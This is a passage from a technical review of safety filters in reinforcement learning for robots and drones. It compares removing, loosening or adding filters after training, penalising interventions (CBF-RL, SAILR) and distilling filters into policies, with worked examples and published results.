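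Even an intervention rate of zero doesn't guarantee that there are no violations. In 3D docking, Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and a penalty triggered no interventions in 1,000 runs, yet broke the speed limit about once per run with the filter off. The filter and the violation count must have used slightly different criteria. Measuring violations independently of the filter, and in the same way in both conditions, would avoid this problem.

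The test also needs a baseline trained without a filter, and it has to run each policy both with and without the filter. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) trained agents with and without a filter, using ten seeds each, but tested each group only in the condition in which it had trained. Agents with a filter violated a constraint 0.2% of the time and agents without one 4.7% of the time. Because the first group was never tested without its filter, these results don't show which policy would be safer without one. The baseline's reward also matters, because a baseline penalized for violations shows what the agent could have learned from them, while an unpenalized one shows what the task reward teaches by itself.

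Finally, the test should report results for each seed. Hamilton and colleagues trained new baseline agents for each filter, although the baselines were trained without one. In 2D docking, this produced four groups of ten PPO agents trained with no filter and no penalty, and their unfiltered success rates were 47%, 37%, 27% and 20%. The groups had the same set-up, so these differences are presumably due to chance. A difference of 12 percentage points between training methods, such as 34% without a penalty and 46% with one, could easily be due to chance too.

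An average can also hide a few bad failures. The drone policies trained with a correction weight of 10 had the same average return with and without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 when the filter was off. Results for each seed would show whether one of the five policies had failed or all of them had become less reliable.

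## Relaxing, replacing or adding a filter after training

After training, an engineer may make a smaller change than removing the filter, such as loosening one that turned out to be too cautious, replacing it with another kind, or adding one to a policy that trained without any. In each case, the policy has to work with a filter it did not train with.

Suppose a robot sets its speed directly every 0.05 seconds. It starts 0.95 m from a wall and always proposes moving toward it at 2 m/s. A CBF filter limits the speed to αh, where h is the distance to the wall. With α = 2, the first limit is 1.9 m/s and each step shortens the distance by 10%, so the robot never touches the wall.

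Now the engineer raises α to 30. The limit stays above 2 m/s until the robot is within 6.7 cm of the wall, so the robot covers 10 cm per step for nine steps and is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 5 cm away. The filter then allows 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 m/s. One step at that speed covers 7.5 cm, which overshoots the wall by 2.5 cm. This filter would be safe in continuous time, but it fails here because α times the step length is 1.5, and any value above 1 lets the robot travel more than the remaining distance in a single step. With no filter, the robot hits the wall at 2 m/s.

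A second policy never proposes more than 2h. The table compares the two policies under the original filter and three alternatives. One alternative is a simplex filter that stops the robot if its next step would reach the wall.

| Filter at deployment | Policy that always proposes 2 m/s | Policy that proposes at most 2h |
|---|---|---|
| CBF, α = 2 (used in training) | Slows down, never touches the wall | Slows down, never touches the wall |
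| CBF, α = 30 | Hits the wall at 1.5 m/s | Same as in training |
| Simplex | Stops abruptly 5 cm from the wall | Same as in training |
| None | Hits the wall at 2 m/s | Same as in training |

Under the training filter, both policies move the robot in exactly the same way. They can be distinguished only by counting interventions, because the filter corrects the first policy at every step and never corrects the second. A policy that triggers no interventions will behave the same under any new filter that permits everything the old one did.

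Tightening a filter is safer but can make the policy fail its task. With α = 1, the filter halves the second policy's speed at every distance, so the robot takes 2.9 seconds instead of 1.4 to get within 5 cm of the wall. It misses any deadline between those times. Adding a filter to a policy trained without one is the extreme form of tightening, and researchers have tested it far more often than the other changes.

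### Adding a shield to a finished policy

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared agents that trained under a shield with agents that received the same shield only after training. They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, terms that refer to the time of training and not to whether the shield acts before or after the policy's choice. A hybrid system combines smooth motion with sudden jumps, such as a ball's flight and its bounce. They used five:

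- a random walk that must cross a finishing line before a deadline, where fast steps cost more than slow ones;
- a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion with as few hits as possible;
- a car that must follow another as closely as possible without crashing;
- a voltage converter that must stay within 0.5 volts of its target with little switching;
- an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank within limits, and preferably low.

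To build a shield, Brorholt and colleagues divided each system's states into small cells and simulated every action from a grid of points in each cell to find which cells the action could lead to. They then solved the resulting game as described for the water tank. Agents trained without a shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. The researchers repeated training ten times per setting and evaluated each agent on 1,000 runs.

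Agents that trained with the shield generally did better than those that received it late. For the car, the agent that received the shield late had an average cost of 11,371, and the shield intervened 13.5 times per run. The agent that trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% lower.

Part of the loss could come from the shield substituting a poor action, since it often has more than one safe action to choose from. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tried different rules for choosing the substitute. The figures are for the car, after 12,000 training runs with a penalty of 10.

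| How the late shield chooses a safe action | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| By the agent's own Q-values | 11,493 | 14.6 |

The best rule recovered only 5% of the loss, so most of the loss came from the policy itself. The best rule also intervened the most, while the rule that intervened least had the largest loss. A low intervention count therefore doesn't reliably show that a filter added after training does little harm.

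### Why a late shield hurts

The thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) describes an earlier version of the bouncing-ball experiment in enough detail to explain the loss. The agent decides ten times a second whether to swing a hammer at the ball. A run lasts two minutes, or about 1,200 decisions. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce, and it "dies" if it leaves the ground at less than 1 m/s. The table gives median results after 12,000 training runs.

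| Training | Swings, no shield | Deaths per run, no shield | Swings, shield on | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, penalty 10 | 0 | 5.06 | 69.2 | 5.8% |
| No shield, penalty 100 | 40.5 | 0.054 | 66.8 | 4.1% |
| No shield, penalty 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 | 63.7 | 3.4% |
| With shield | not tested | not tested | 36.9 | not reported |

With a penalty of 10, the agent learned never to swing, even with about five deaths per run. After the shield was turned on, it made all the swings.

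More surprisingly, the late shield raised swings by 61% for the agent with a penalty of 1,000, even though that agent already died only once in about 170 runs. The shield overrode 3.4% of the agent's decisions, or about 41 per run. It overrides only by forcing a swing, so it made roughly two thirds of the 64 swings per run.

Almost none of those 41 swings were needed to keep this agent's ball alive. The shield assumes that every bounce loses the maximum possible energy, and forces a swing as soon as waiting might lead to a death. The agent had learned from typical bounces, and its plan to swing a little later nearly always worked. A penalty for deaths cannot teach the agent when the shield will intervene, because the shield forbids many actions that hardly ever lead to a death.

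Brorholt suggests that the shield may also force swings at poor points in the ball's arc. The hammer reaches the ball only above 4 metres, and adds much more energy when the ball is rising than when it is falling. If the ball is rising at 3 m/s, a hit sends it down at 6.7 to 7 m/s. If it is falling at 3 m/s, a hit only speeds it up to 4 m/s, which adds less than a fifth as much energy. The agent that trained with the shield could learn to swing at good moments before the shield had to act, and needed fewer swings than any agent that kept the ball alive without a shield.

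On the random walk, late shielding hurt performance less, although the shield overrode a larger share of actions. An agent trained with a penalty of 100 took about 8.6 steps per run, and the shield changed 0.8 of them, or nearly 10%. Each override replaces a slow step with a fast one, which costs more but still brings the agent closer to the line, whereas a badly timed swing leaves the ball with little energy and may soon require another swing.

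The general problem, according to *FAITH*, is that a projection filter keeps each correction small without accounting for the reward lost later, and a fixed policy cannot adapt to that loss. *FAITH* avoids a sudden change by starting with a filter that passes nearly every action and making it stricter while the policy is still learning.

### Chattering and the drone experiments

A late filter can also make a machine move erratically. Suppose the wall in the first example is instead a painted line that the robot must not cross, and the filter has α = 30. After the robot overshoots by 2.5 cm, the filter makes it back up at 0.75 m/s, which takes it to 1.25 cm in front of the line. The policy still proposes 2 m/s, so the robot crosses the line again, by 0.6 cm, and has to back up again. Control engineers call this oscillation chattering. It happens when a controller keeps proposing actions that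 would violate a constraint and the filter keeps correcting them. The policy that proposes at most 2h never causes chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering in the drone experiments whose filter-off results appear in the previous section. Their measure is the size of the changes between successive commands,

√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_{k−1})/δt‖² ),

where u_k is the command at step k and δt is the length of a step. A higher value means jerkier control.

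Training with the filter differed from ordinary training in three ways: the filter corrected the agents' actions, the agents lost reward for each correction, and each run began in a safe state. An engineer can use each change separately. To find a safe starting state, the program draws a random state, uses the filter to look for a safe path from it, and draws again if the filter finds none.

In simulation, combining all three gave the best return. The table compares this combination with ordinary training. The filter was on in every test.

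| Training | Return | Jerkiness | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 4.7 | 67% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199 | 3.2 | 75% |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

The first policy's score fell from 222 to 200 under the filter. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because parts of the path are off limits. But a policy that trained with the filter scored 214 under the same restriction, so about 14 of the 22 lost points came from the mismatch between policy and filter.

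Training with a penalty for violations instead of a filter recovered 10 of those 14 points and removed most of the chattering. The remaining advantage of 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. The filter's clearest benefit was preventing nearly all violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the filter treated its limits as soft so that it could always find a solution.

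Agents trained with the filter and safe starts also learned in fewer steps. They reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents trained the ordinary way, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes, so reaching 200 in simulation would have taken roughly twice the computing time. On hardware, where each step takes real time and causes wear, needing fewer steps would matter more.

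Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, around a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The policies had trained in a simulator that randomly varied the dynamics. Each policy made five flights with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 264 | 237 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 312 | 144 |
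| All three changes, correction weight 0.1 | 314 | 235 |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 316 | 200 |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 306 | 154 |

The best policy trained with the filter earned 20% more reward than the unpenalised baseline but only 1.4% more than the penalised one, which also flew more smoothly. Adding the filter after training did little harm to a drone that had already learned the limits. The drone's penalty and filter covered the same limits on position, speed and tilt. In the bouncing-ball task, the penalty covered only deaths while the shield forbade much more, and the penalised agents still lost a lot of performance when the shield was added.

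Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way "may grow dependent on the safety filter" and perform badly without it. They do not consider this dependence a problem if the filter stays on, and they recommend the correction penalty to reduce it.

### Filters that suit a finished policy

The choice of filter matters more when the policy can't be retrained, for example because another company supplied it. The policies in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* are reliable only in situations like those in their demonstrations, and a CBF filter can push the robot out of those situations. An alternative filter slows the robot down when a person is near but keeps it on its planned path. In simulation, task success with this filter was 51% higher than with the CBF filter.

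*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) added several learned filters to two policies after training, one learned through reinforcement learning and the other by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The strictest filter also avoids states that its model cannot predict well.

| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
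|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Strictest | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation | Less strict | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Imitation | Strictest | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

The strictest filter changed about 38% of each policy's steps. With the reinforcement-learning policy, two thirds of the prevented failures became safe successes. With the imitation policy, most became unfinished runs, so the robot was safer but hardly more useful. The less strict filter raised the imitation policy's failure rate, possibly because its corrections led the robot into states that neither the policy nor the filter handled well.

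### Changing a threshold, margin or model

Very few published experiments train a policy at one filter setting and run it at another. The clearest example is in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the study of the game Snake. One agent trained with a lenient shield, which blocked only corridors where a collision was more likely than not (a risk threshold λ of 0.5). Another trained with the same deductions but a strict shield (λ = 0.01). Both were then tested with the strict shield. The agent trained with the lenient shield won 925 of 1,000 games, and the other won 919. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six wins in that many games, so tightening the shield did no measurable harm.

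Even the agent that trained with no shield did almost as well under the strict shield. A simpler agent in the same study won only 54 of 100 games when the shield was added after training, while an agent of the same kind that trained with the shield won 96. The simpler agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it couldn't locate the other snake or learn which moves caused collisions. The 100-point losses probably distorted its estimate of the value of approaching an apple, and adding a shield later could not undo that. The stronger agent saw the whole map, so it could learn to avoid collisions separately from learning to collect apples.

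The study did not test loosening the shield. The agents trained with λ = 0.01 played with that threshold or with no shield, never with λ = 0.5. An engineer who wants to relax a filter slightly therefore has little evidence except removal tests, which measure the effect of a much larger change.

Changing the filter is often easy. *AnySafe* (2025) proves that an engineer can set the threshold of its learned filter after training. The filter learns a safety value from a margin function, which measures how far each state is from failure. Subtracting a constant δ from the margin in every state before training has the same effect as applying δ as a threshold to the original value afterwards, so the filter doesn't need retraining. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) raises its threshold after training to compensate for errors in the learned values. These results concern the filter's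 accuracy and caution, but a policy trained at the old threshold may still propose 2 m/s wherever the old filter would have corrected it.

An engineer can also loosen a shield without intending to. In Brorholt's experiments, dividing the states into smaller cells made the shield more permissive, because a shield with larger cells has to treat more actions as unsafe. If an engineer uses a faster computer to recompute a shield with smaller cells, the new shield could therefore allow actions that the old one blocked during training. Brorholt suggests that a finer shield might reduce the performance lost when a shield is added only after training, but did not test this.

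The drone experiments included two such changes, but neither was tested separately. In training, the filter minimised only its correction to the current action. In the tests, it minimised the corrections to the current and next actions together, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found reduced chattering for all policies. For the real flights, they also replaced the filter's model of the drone, fitted to simulated flights, with one fitted to real flights. The policies trained with the old model still earned the highest returns, but the effect of the change on their returns is unknown because no real flights used the old model.

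Proofs that filtering need not reduce the achievable return don't cover relaxing, replacing or adding a filter after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* and *Turning Safety into Competence* both assume that the same filter stays in place from training to deployment.

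## Penalising interventions

Loosening a filter doesn't affect a policy that never triggers it. The usual way to train such a policy is to subtract reward whenever the filter intervenes. Whether this works depends on the size and shape of the penalty, and on whether a safe alternative action is available.

### How a penalty breaks the tie

In the earlier example of action aliasing, the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and the filter replaces every higher proposal with 1, so they all earn the same return as proposing 1, which is 0.84. The table shows how these returns change under three penalties: 0.1 for any intervention, 0.1 times the size of the correction, and 0.1 times its square.

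| Proposed action | No penalty | Constant | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.839 | 0.83999 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.44 | −0.76 |

All three penalties make unsafe proposals worse than the safe action 1. The constant penalty leaves the return flat above 1, so a policy that proposes 5 still gets no signal about which way to move unless its exploration reaches the safe range. With the other two, the return rises toward the safe range from every unsafe proposal. The squared penalty has the strongest effect on extreme proposals but very little on a proposal just over the limit, where the constant penalty still applies in full.

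Experiments mostly favour penalties that grow with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose the squared distance for their drone after trying alternatives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none. It also shows that, in a single fixed state of its navigation task, a squared penalty in the reward moved the policy's proposed action toward the best safe action over 50 updates.

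The penalty must be stored with the proposed action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deducts the plain distance, stresses that the buffer used to train the policy must store the proposed action rather than the filtered one. If the buffer paired the penalty with the executed action, the critic in the example would learn that action 1 sometimes earns −0.76, and the policy would avoid a safe action.

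### Why the penalty can be free

For a deterministic policy, a penalty need not lower the best achievable return. Given the best policy for the filtered system without a penalty, we can build a second policy that proposes whatever the filter would have executed for the first. The filter passes all these proposals, so the robot moves exactly as before, earns the same task reward and incurs no penalty. Penalties can only reduce the return, so no policy can do better, and any policy that incurs them does worse.

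The argument holds for any positive penalty, however small, under three conditions. The filter must accept its own corrections when the policy proposes them, and the policy must be able to output them. The policy also needs the information the filter uses to choose them, because otherwise it can't work out what to propose.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reason that an optimal policy would never trigger a correction, but they warn that training may not find such a policy. In their drone tests, policies trained with higher penalty weights violated fewer constraints once the filter was off, but all of them still violated some.

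### Exploration noise and caution

Algorithms such as PPO draw actions at random during training, so even a policy with a safe average action sometimes proposes an unsafe one. Suppose a robot's reward equals its executed speed and the filter caps that speed at 1. The policy draws its proposed speeds from a normal distribution, and the penalty is a weight times the square of any excess over 1. The table shows the average proposal that maximises expected reward minus the expected penalty.

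| Penalty weight | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

With a high penalty weight and a lot of noise, the policy almost stops, because that is the only way to keep its random proposals under the limit. If the noise shrinks during training, the best average proposal moves back toward 1.

With a low weight, the squared penalty is so weak near the limit that the best average action lies slightly above it. Engineers usually switch off the noise at deployment and use the average action, so without a filter this robot would exceed its limit by 5% to 9% at every step. A penalty can therefore make a policy too cautious or leave it slightly unsafe, depending on its weight, which the engineer has to find by trial and error.

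Both problems have probably occurred in practice. With the filter on, the drone earned less reward at a correction weight of 100 than at a weight of 1. Drones that trained without a filter failed to learn at all when the penalty per violation was above 1. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, larger weights in the reward significantly worsened TD3's return on the pendulum. At the other extreme, very small penalties may explain why some of the docking agents kept speeding.

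### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce policies that need no filter at deployment. During training, it combines the closed-form CBF filter described in the first section with a two-part penalty. The filter corrects a proposal u_prop whenever a·u_prop falls below b, and the reward for each step includes

r_CBF = w [ min(a·u_prop − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_prop − u_exec‖²/σ²) − 1 ],

where u_exec is the executed action. In their navigation task, w is 100 and σ is 0.5. The first term is the amount by which the proposal misses the filter's condition. The second falls from 0 toward −1 as the correction grows.

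The earlier example had a robot 0.5 metres from a wall, with a limit of 1 m/s toward it.

| Proposed speed toward the wall | First term | Second term | Reward after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 m/s | −0.05 | −0.01 | −6 |
| 1.5 m/s | −0.5 | −0.63 | −113 |
| 3.0 m/s | −2 | −1 | −300 |

The first term has the same slope however small the excess, so it avoids the weakness of a squared penalty near the limit. It also keeps growing for extreme proposals, where the second term is flat.

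These deductions are large compared with the rest of the reward. The robot earns up to 20 per step for progress toward the goal and 1 for arriving, and loses 1 for a collision. The deduction for a single proposal that is 0.5 m/s too fast is larger than the reward for five steps of progress at full speed.

At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity, and the program computes a and b from the nearest obstacle or wall. If the proposal violates the condition, the program corrects it. The simulated robot moves at the executed velocity, but the penalty depends on the proposal. PPO updates the policy from the rewards. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same scheme, specifies that the update uses the policy's original action.

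*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) presents a faster way to compute the filter, so CBF-RL can use several constraints at once instead of only the one for the nearest hazard.

### The navigation ablation

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the navigation policy: one with both the filter and the penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. They trained each version for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments, then tested it in 1,000 random environments, where success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

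| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter look equally good while it is on. When it is removed, the filter-only policy fails more often than the policy trained without a safeguard. The unsafeguarded policy could learn from its collisions during training. The filter-only policy had no collisions to learn from and received no penalty for proposing actions that would have caused them.

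The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered success. Success was 91.9% with the penalty alone and 92.7% with the filter added, a difference of eight successes in 1,000 that could easily be chance. The filter did make training faster and prevent violations during it.

The filter contributed more when the robot's motion was unpredictable. Yang and colleagues added random velocity errors, scaled to 20% of the robot's top speed. Without the filter, the success rate fell to 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty and to 91.7% for the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter. This four-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments. It could still be due to chance differences between training runs, since the published results give one figure per method and no spread across runs.

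The "penalty only" version still requires most of the filter. To set the reward, the program has to evaluate the barrier function and compute the correction at every step, even though it doesn't apply the correction. Because unsafe actions go uncorrected, this version suits simulation, where collisions are harmless, but not hardware.

The policy trained with both had learned most of what the filter does, but it still failed in 7.3% of runs without the filter, compared with 1% of runs with it.

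### CBF-RL on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation to the real robot with no further training and no filter. Each policy sets target positions for the 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second.

In the first task, the robot receives commands to walk into obstacles and has to avoid them. A camera locates the obstacles, which the software treats as cylinders. The robot changed its own velocity to keep clear of them despite the commands.

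The second task is the stair climbing mentioned in the first section. The training filter is given the position of the next riser, but the policy has to infer where the stairs are from the recent motion of its joints and body. The policy therefore can't simply reproduce the filter's correction, and the argument that the penalty won't reduce performance doesn't apply. The critic, which is needed only in training, also received a height map of the ground.

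The robot climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and outdoor concrete stairs of similar height. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which a robot using a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates, and they didn't test the filter or the penalty alone on the robot. The stair-climbing reward also had a modified foot-clearance term and a penalty for force on the swinging foot, both of which may have contributed to the result.

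Later humanoid projects have adopted the method. *HULK* applies it to a robot that exerts force on objects while walking, and removes the filter and the penalty at deployment. The paper states that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not cover the unfiltered policy. In *PAC-MAN* (2026), a humanoid learns to dodge balls using only its onboard sensors, while the training program computes the barrier from the exact positions of the ball and the robot's limbs.

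### SAILR

Under CBF-RL, a robot that triggers an intervention receives a penalty but continues its run and can keep earning reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proposed a harsher scheme called SAILR, in which the learner treats an intervention as the end of the run. They also proved a bound on how unsafe the resulting policy can be without the filter.

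SAILR uses a form of simplex filter with a backup policy, such as braking. For each proposed action it estimates a risk, Q̄(s, a), which is roughly the probability of a later failure if the agent takes that action once and the backup policy controls it from then on. The filter intervenes if the proposal is riskier than the backup by more than a threshold η:

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η.

The proposal's risk minus the backup's risk is called an advantage, and the filter intervenes when it exceeds a threshold, η. Suppose η is 0.05. If the proposal carries a 30% risk and the backup 2%, the filter intervenes. If the risks are 95% and 94%, it lets the proposal through, because the backup would barely reduce the risk. A rule based on the proposal's risk alone would intervene in both cases.

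After an intervention, the backup policy brings the real system to safety, but the learner's data end at the rejected action. The program gives that action a negative reward and records a move to a permanent state where the reward is always zero. Wagener and colleagues call the resulting learning problem a surrogate, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

At the ledge from the earlier example, "forward" would now incur a penalty and end the run, and the learner would not receive the reward for the filter's turn. In longer tasks, the loss of future rewards matters more than the penalty. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a full run has a discounted return of 100. If exploration noise triggered an intervention on 1% of steps, the expected return would fall to about 49, so the learner has a strong incentive to stay well inside the permitted region.

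### When any penalty is enough

Wagener and colleagues prove that any negative penalty, however small, makes every optimal policy of the surrogate problem avoid interventions, provided that the rejected set is "partial". The set is partial if, wherever the filter would reject some action, it would permit at least one other. The proof resembles the argument for deterministic policies above. A policy that proposes a rejected action can propose a permitted one instead, avoiding the penalty and continuing to earn reward. The advantage rule guarantees that the rejected set is partial, because the least risky action is never riskier than the backup. If the backup can do things that the policy can't, such as cutting the power, the engineer has to check separately that the set is partial.

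Their counterexample shows what happens without it. In state 1, the agent earns 1 for moving to state 2 and nothing for moving to state 3. In state 2, the filter rejects every action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of −1, moving to state 2 is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the best policy goes there. Without the filter, this policy always ends in the unsafe state.

A penalty of −2 would prevent this. But if the trap comes 20 steps after the reward, discounting reduces the penalty's effect, so it would have to be below −8. At 50 steps, it would have to be below −194. No fixed penalty works for every problem, and Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties make learning unstable.

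*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates the required size for a related scheme in which the penalty begins only on reaching an unsafe state. There the agent loses C at every step from then on, and C must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the longest delay between an action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.22 for a delay of 20 steps and 1.73 for 100. SAILR avoids this dependence on the delay by applying its penalty at the dangerous action.

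### The guarantee without a filter

With a penalty of −1, the probability that the learned policy fails when it runs without the filter is at most

Q̄(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Discounting makes later failures count for less here. The first term is the estimated risk of using the backup policy from the start. σ measures how far the risk estimates can fall short of being cautious, and ε is the gap between the learned policy's return and the best return in the surrogate problem.

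If the backup's risk is 1%, η and σ are zero and ε is 0.02, the learned policy fails with a probability of at most 3%. The bound grows quickly as η, σ or ε increases. With γ = 0.99, every 0.001 of threshold or estimation error adds 10 percentage points. A policy that earns a return of 99 out of a possible 100 has ε = 1, which makes the bound useless, although a larger penalty would reduce this term in proportion. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.08, which alone adds 8 to the bound, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem explains why the method should work, but doesn't guarantee that the policies they trained are safe.

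They also show that the learned policy's return is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any other policy, where P is the discounted probability that the filter would have overridden the other policy. If P is 1% and γ is 0.99, the first term is 2, out of a maximum possible return of 100. An overcautious filter raises P and so can exclude the best policies.

### Tests of SAILR

Wagener and colleagues trained policies with PPO and evaluated them without the filter. They compared SAILR with three methods that treat safety as a limit on average cost, one of which also filters actions using a learned critic.

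In the first task, a point-shaped robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The backup policy brakes. SAILR had fewer violations in training than the other methods, and its policies were safer and earned more reward once deployed. This held even when the filter's model used half the robot's true mass. In a further test, the researchers removed the safety margin from the cost function. With the wrong mass and no margin, violations accumulated during training, and both return and safety got worse.

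The second task was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed while one part of its body must stay within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared two filters. One predicted the height one step ahead and ended the run if that height was outside a slightly narrower range. The other planned 16 steps ahead.

Policies trained with the one-step filter never violated the constraint in training but were consistently unsafe without the filter, while those trained with the 16-step filter were consistently safe without it. This is probably because the one-step filter intervenes too late. When the runner is already falling, every action may lead out of the permitted range, so the filter may reject all actions instead of only some, and a policy can gain reward by running fast until the filter stops it.

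A comparison of penalty sizes supports this explanation. Any non-zero penalty made the policies safe with the 16-step filter, but only a relatively large one did so with the one-step filter. For both filters, larger penalties made the policies safer and lowered their return.

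## Distilling the filter into the policy

A penalty marks a proposal as bad, but the learning algorithm still has to find a better one by trial and error. The filter has already computed a better one. Distillation treats the filter's action as the correct answer and trains the policy network to output it, usually by minimising the average over many states of

‖π(s) − F(s, u)‖²,

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and F(s, u) is the filter's response to a proposal u. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it avoids action aliasing. In the earlier example, the filter replaces proposals of 1.5 and 5 with 1, so both earn the same return. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 16, so the loss pushes both proposals toward 1, and pushes the extreme one harder.

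The engineer can give the filter either the policy's own proposed action or one from a simple hand-written controller, such as a controller that drives straight at the goal. If the policy proposes the action, the loss is the distance loss that Markgraf and colleagues tested, which drops to zero as soon as the proposal is safe. If the controller proposes it, the network learns a complete behaviour as well as the limits on it.

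The result also depends on which states the filter provides actions for. In the earlier coverage-gap example, a robot 2 cm inside its safety margin (h = −0.02) has to back away from the wall, and a policy trained only on filtered runs may never have learned to do so.

### States from filtered runs

The cheapest data are the executed actions that training has already stored. A supervised loss can use them because, unlike PPO's update, it doesn't assume that the policy chose them. (PPO agents that learned from such actions failed in Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests.)

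*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this approach. The executed action is the sum of the policy's output, the output of a second network trained on the filter's past corrections, and a new correction from the filter. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s and the limit is 1 m/s, the filter at first corrects by −0.5 m/s. In later rounds, the second network outputs about −0.5 m/s, so the filter's correction is close to zero.

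Cheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the permitted range. In the run they show for the last policy, the pendulum settled upright and the filter was inactive. But the filter remained part of the controller, and they did not test the two networks without it. All of the second network's training data came from filtered runs, so it had no examples from outside the safe set.

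### States from the learner's own runs

The same weakness affects any network that imitates an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a network that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. A single mistake can take the network into states the expert never visited, where it keeps making more, so over a run of T steps on its own it can make as many as T²ε mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

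Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects answers where the learner actually goes:

- Train a network on the expert's runs.
- Let the network control the system, and record the expert's action in every state it reaches.
- Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is about uTε, where ε is now the learner's error in the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake wrecks the robot, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

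Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering. Training on more laps driven by the person did not reduce falls, because the laps were alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

A safety filter can replace the expert in DAgger, but DAgger lets a partly trained policy control the system. This does little harm in simulation, but on hardware it brings back the crashes that the filter was supposed to prevent. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that DAgger does not take safety into account. They train several networks and let the learner act only where the networks agree closely enough. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) instead trains a second policy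 to predict whether the learner's action can be trusted. Both methods restrict the learner to states where it is probably competent, so the data still contain few of the states in which it would fail.

### Synthetic states

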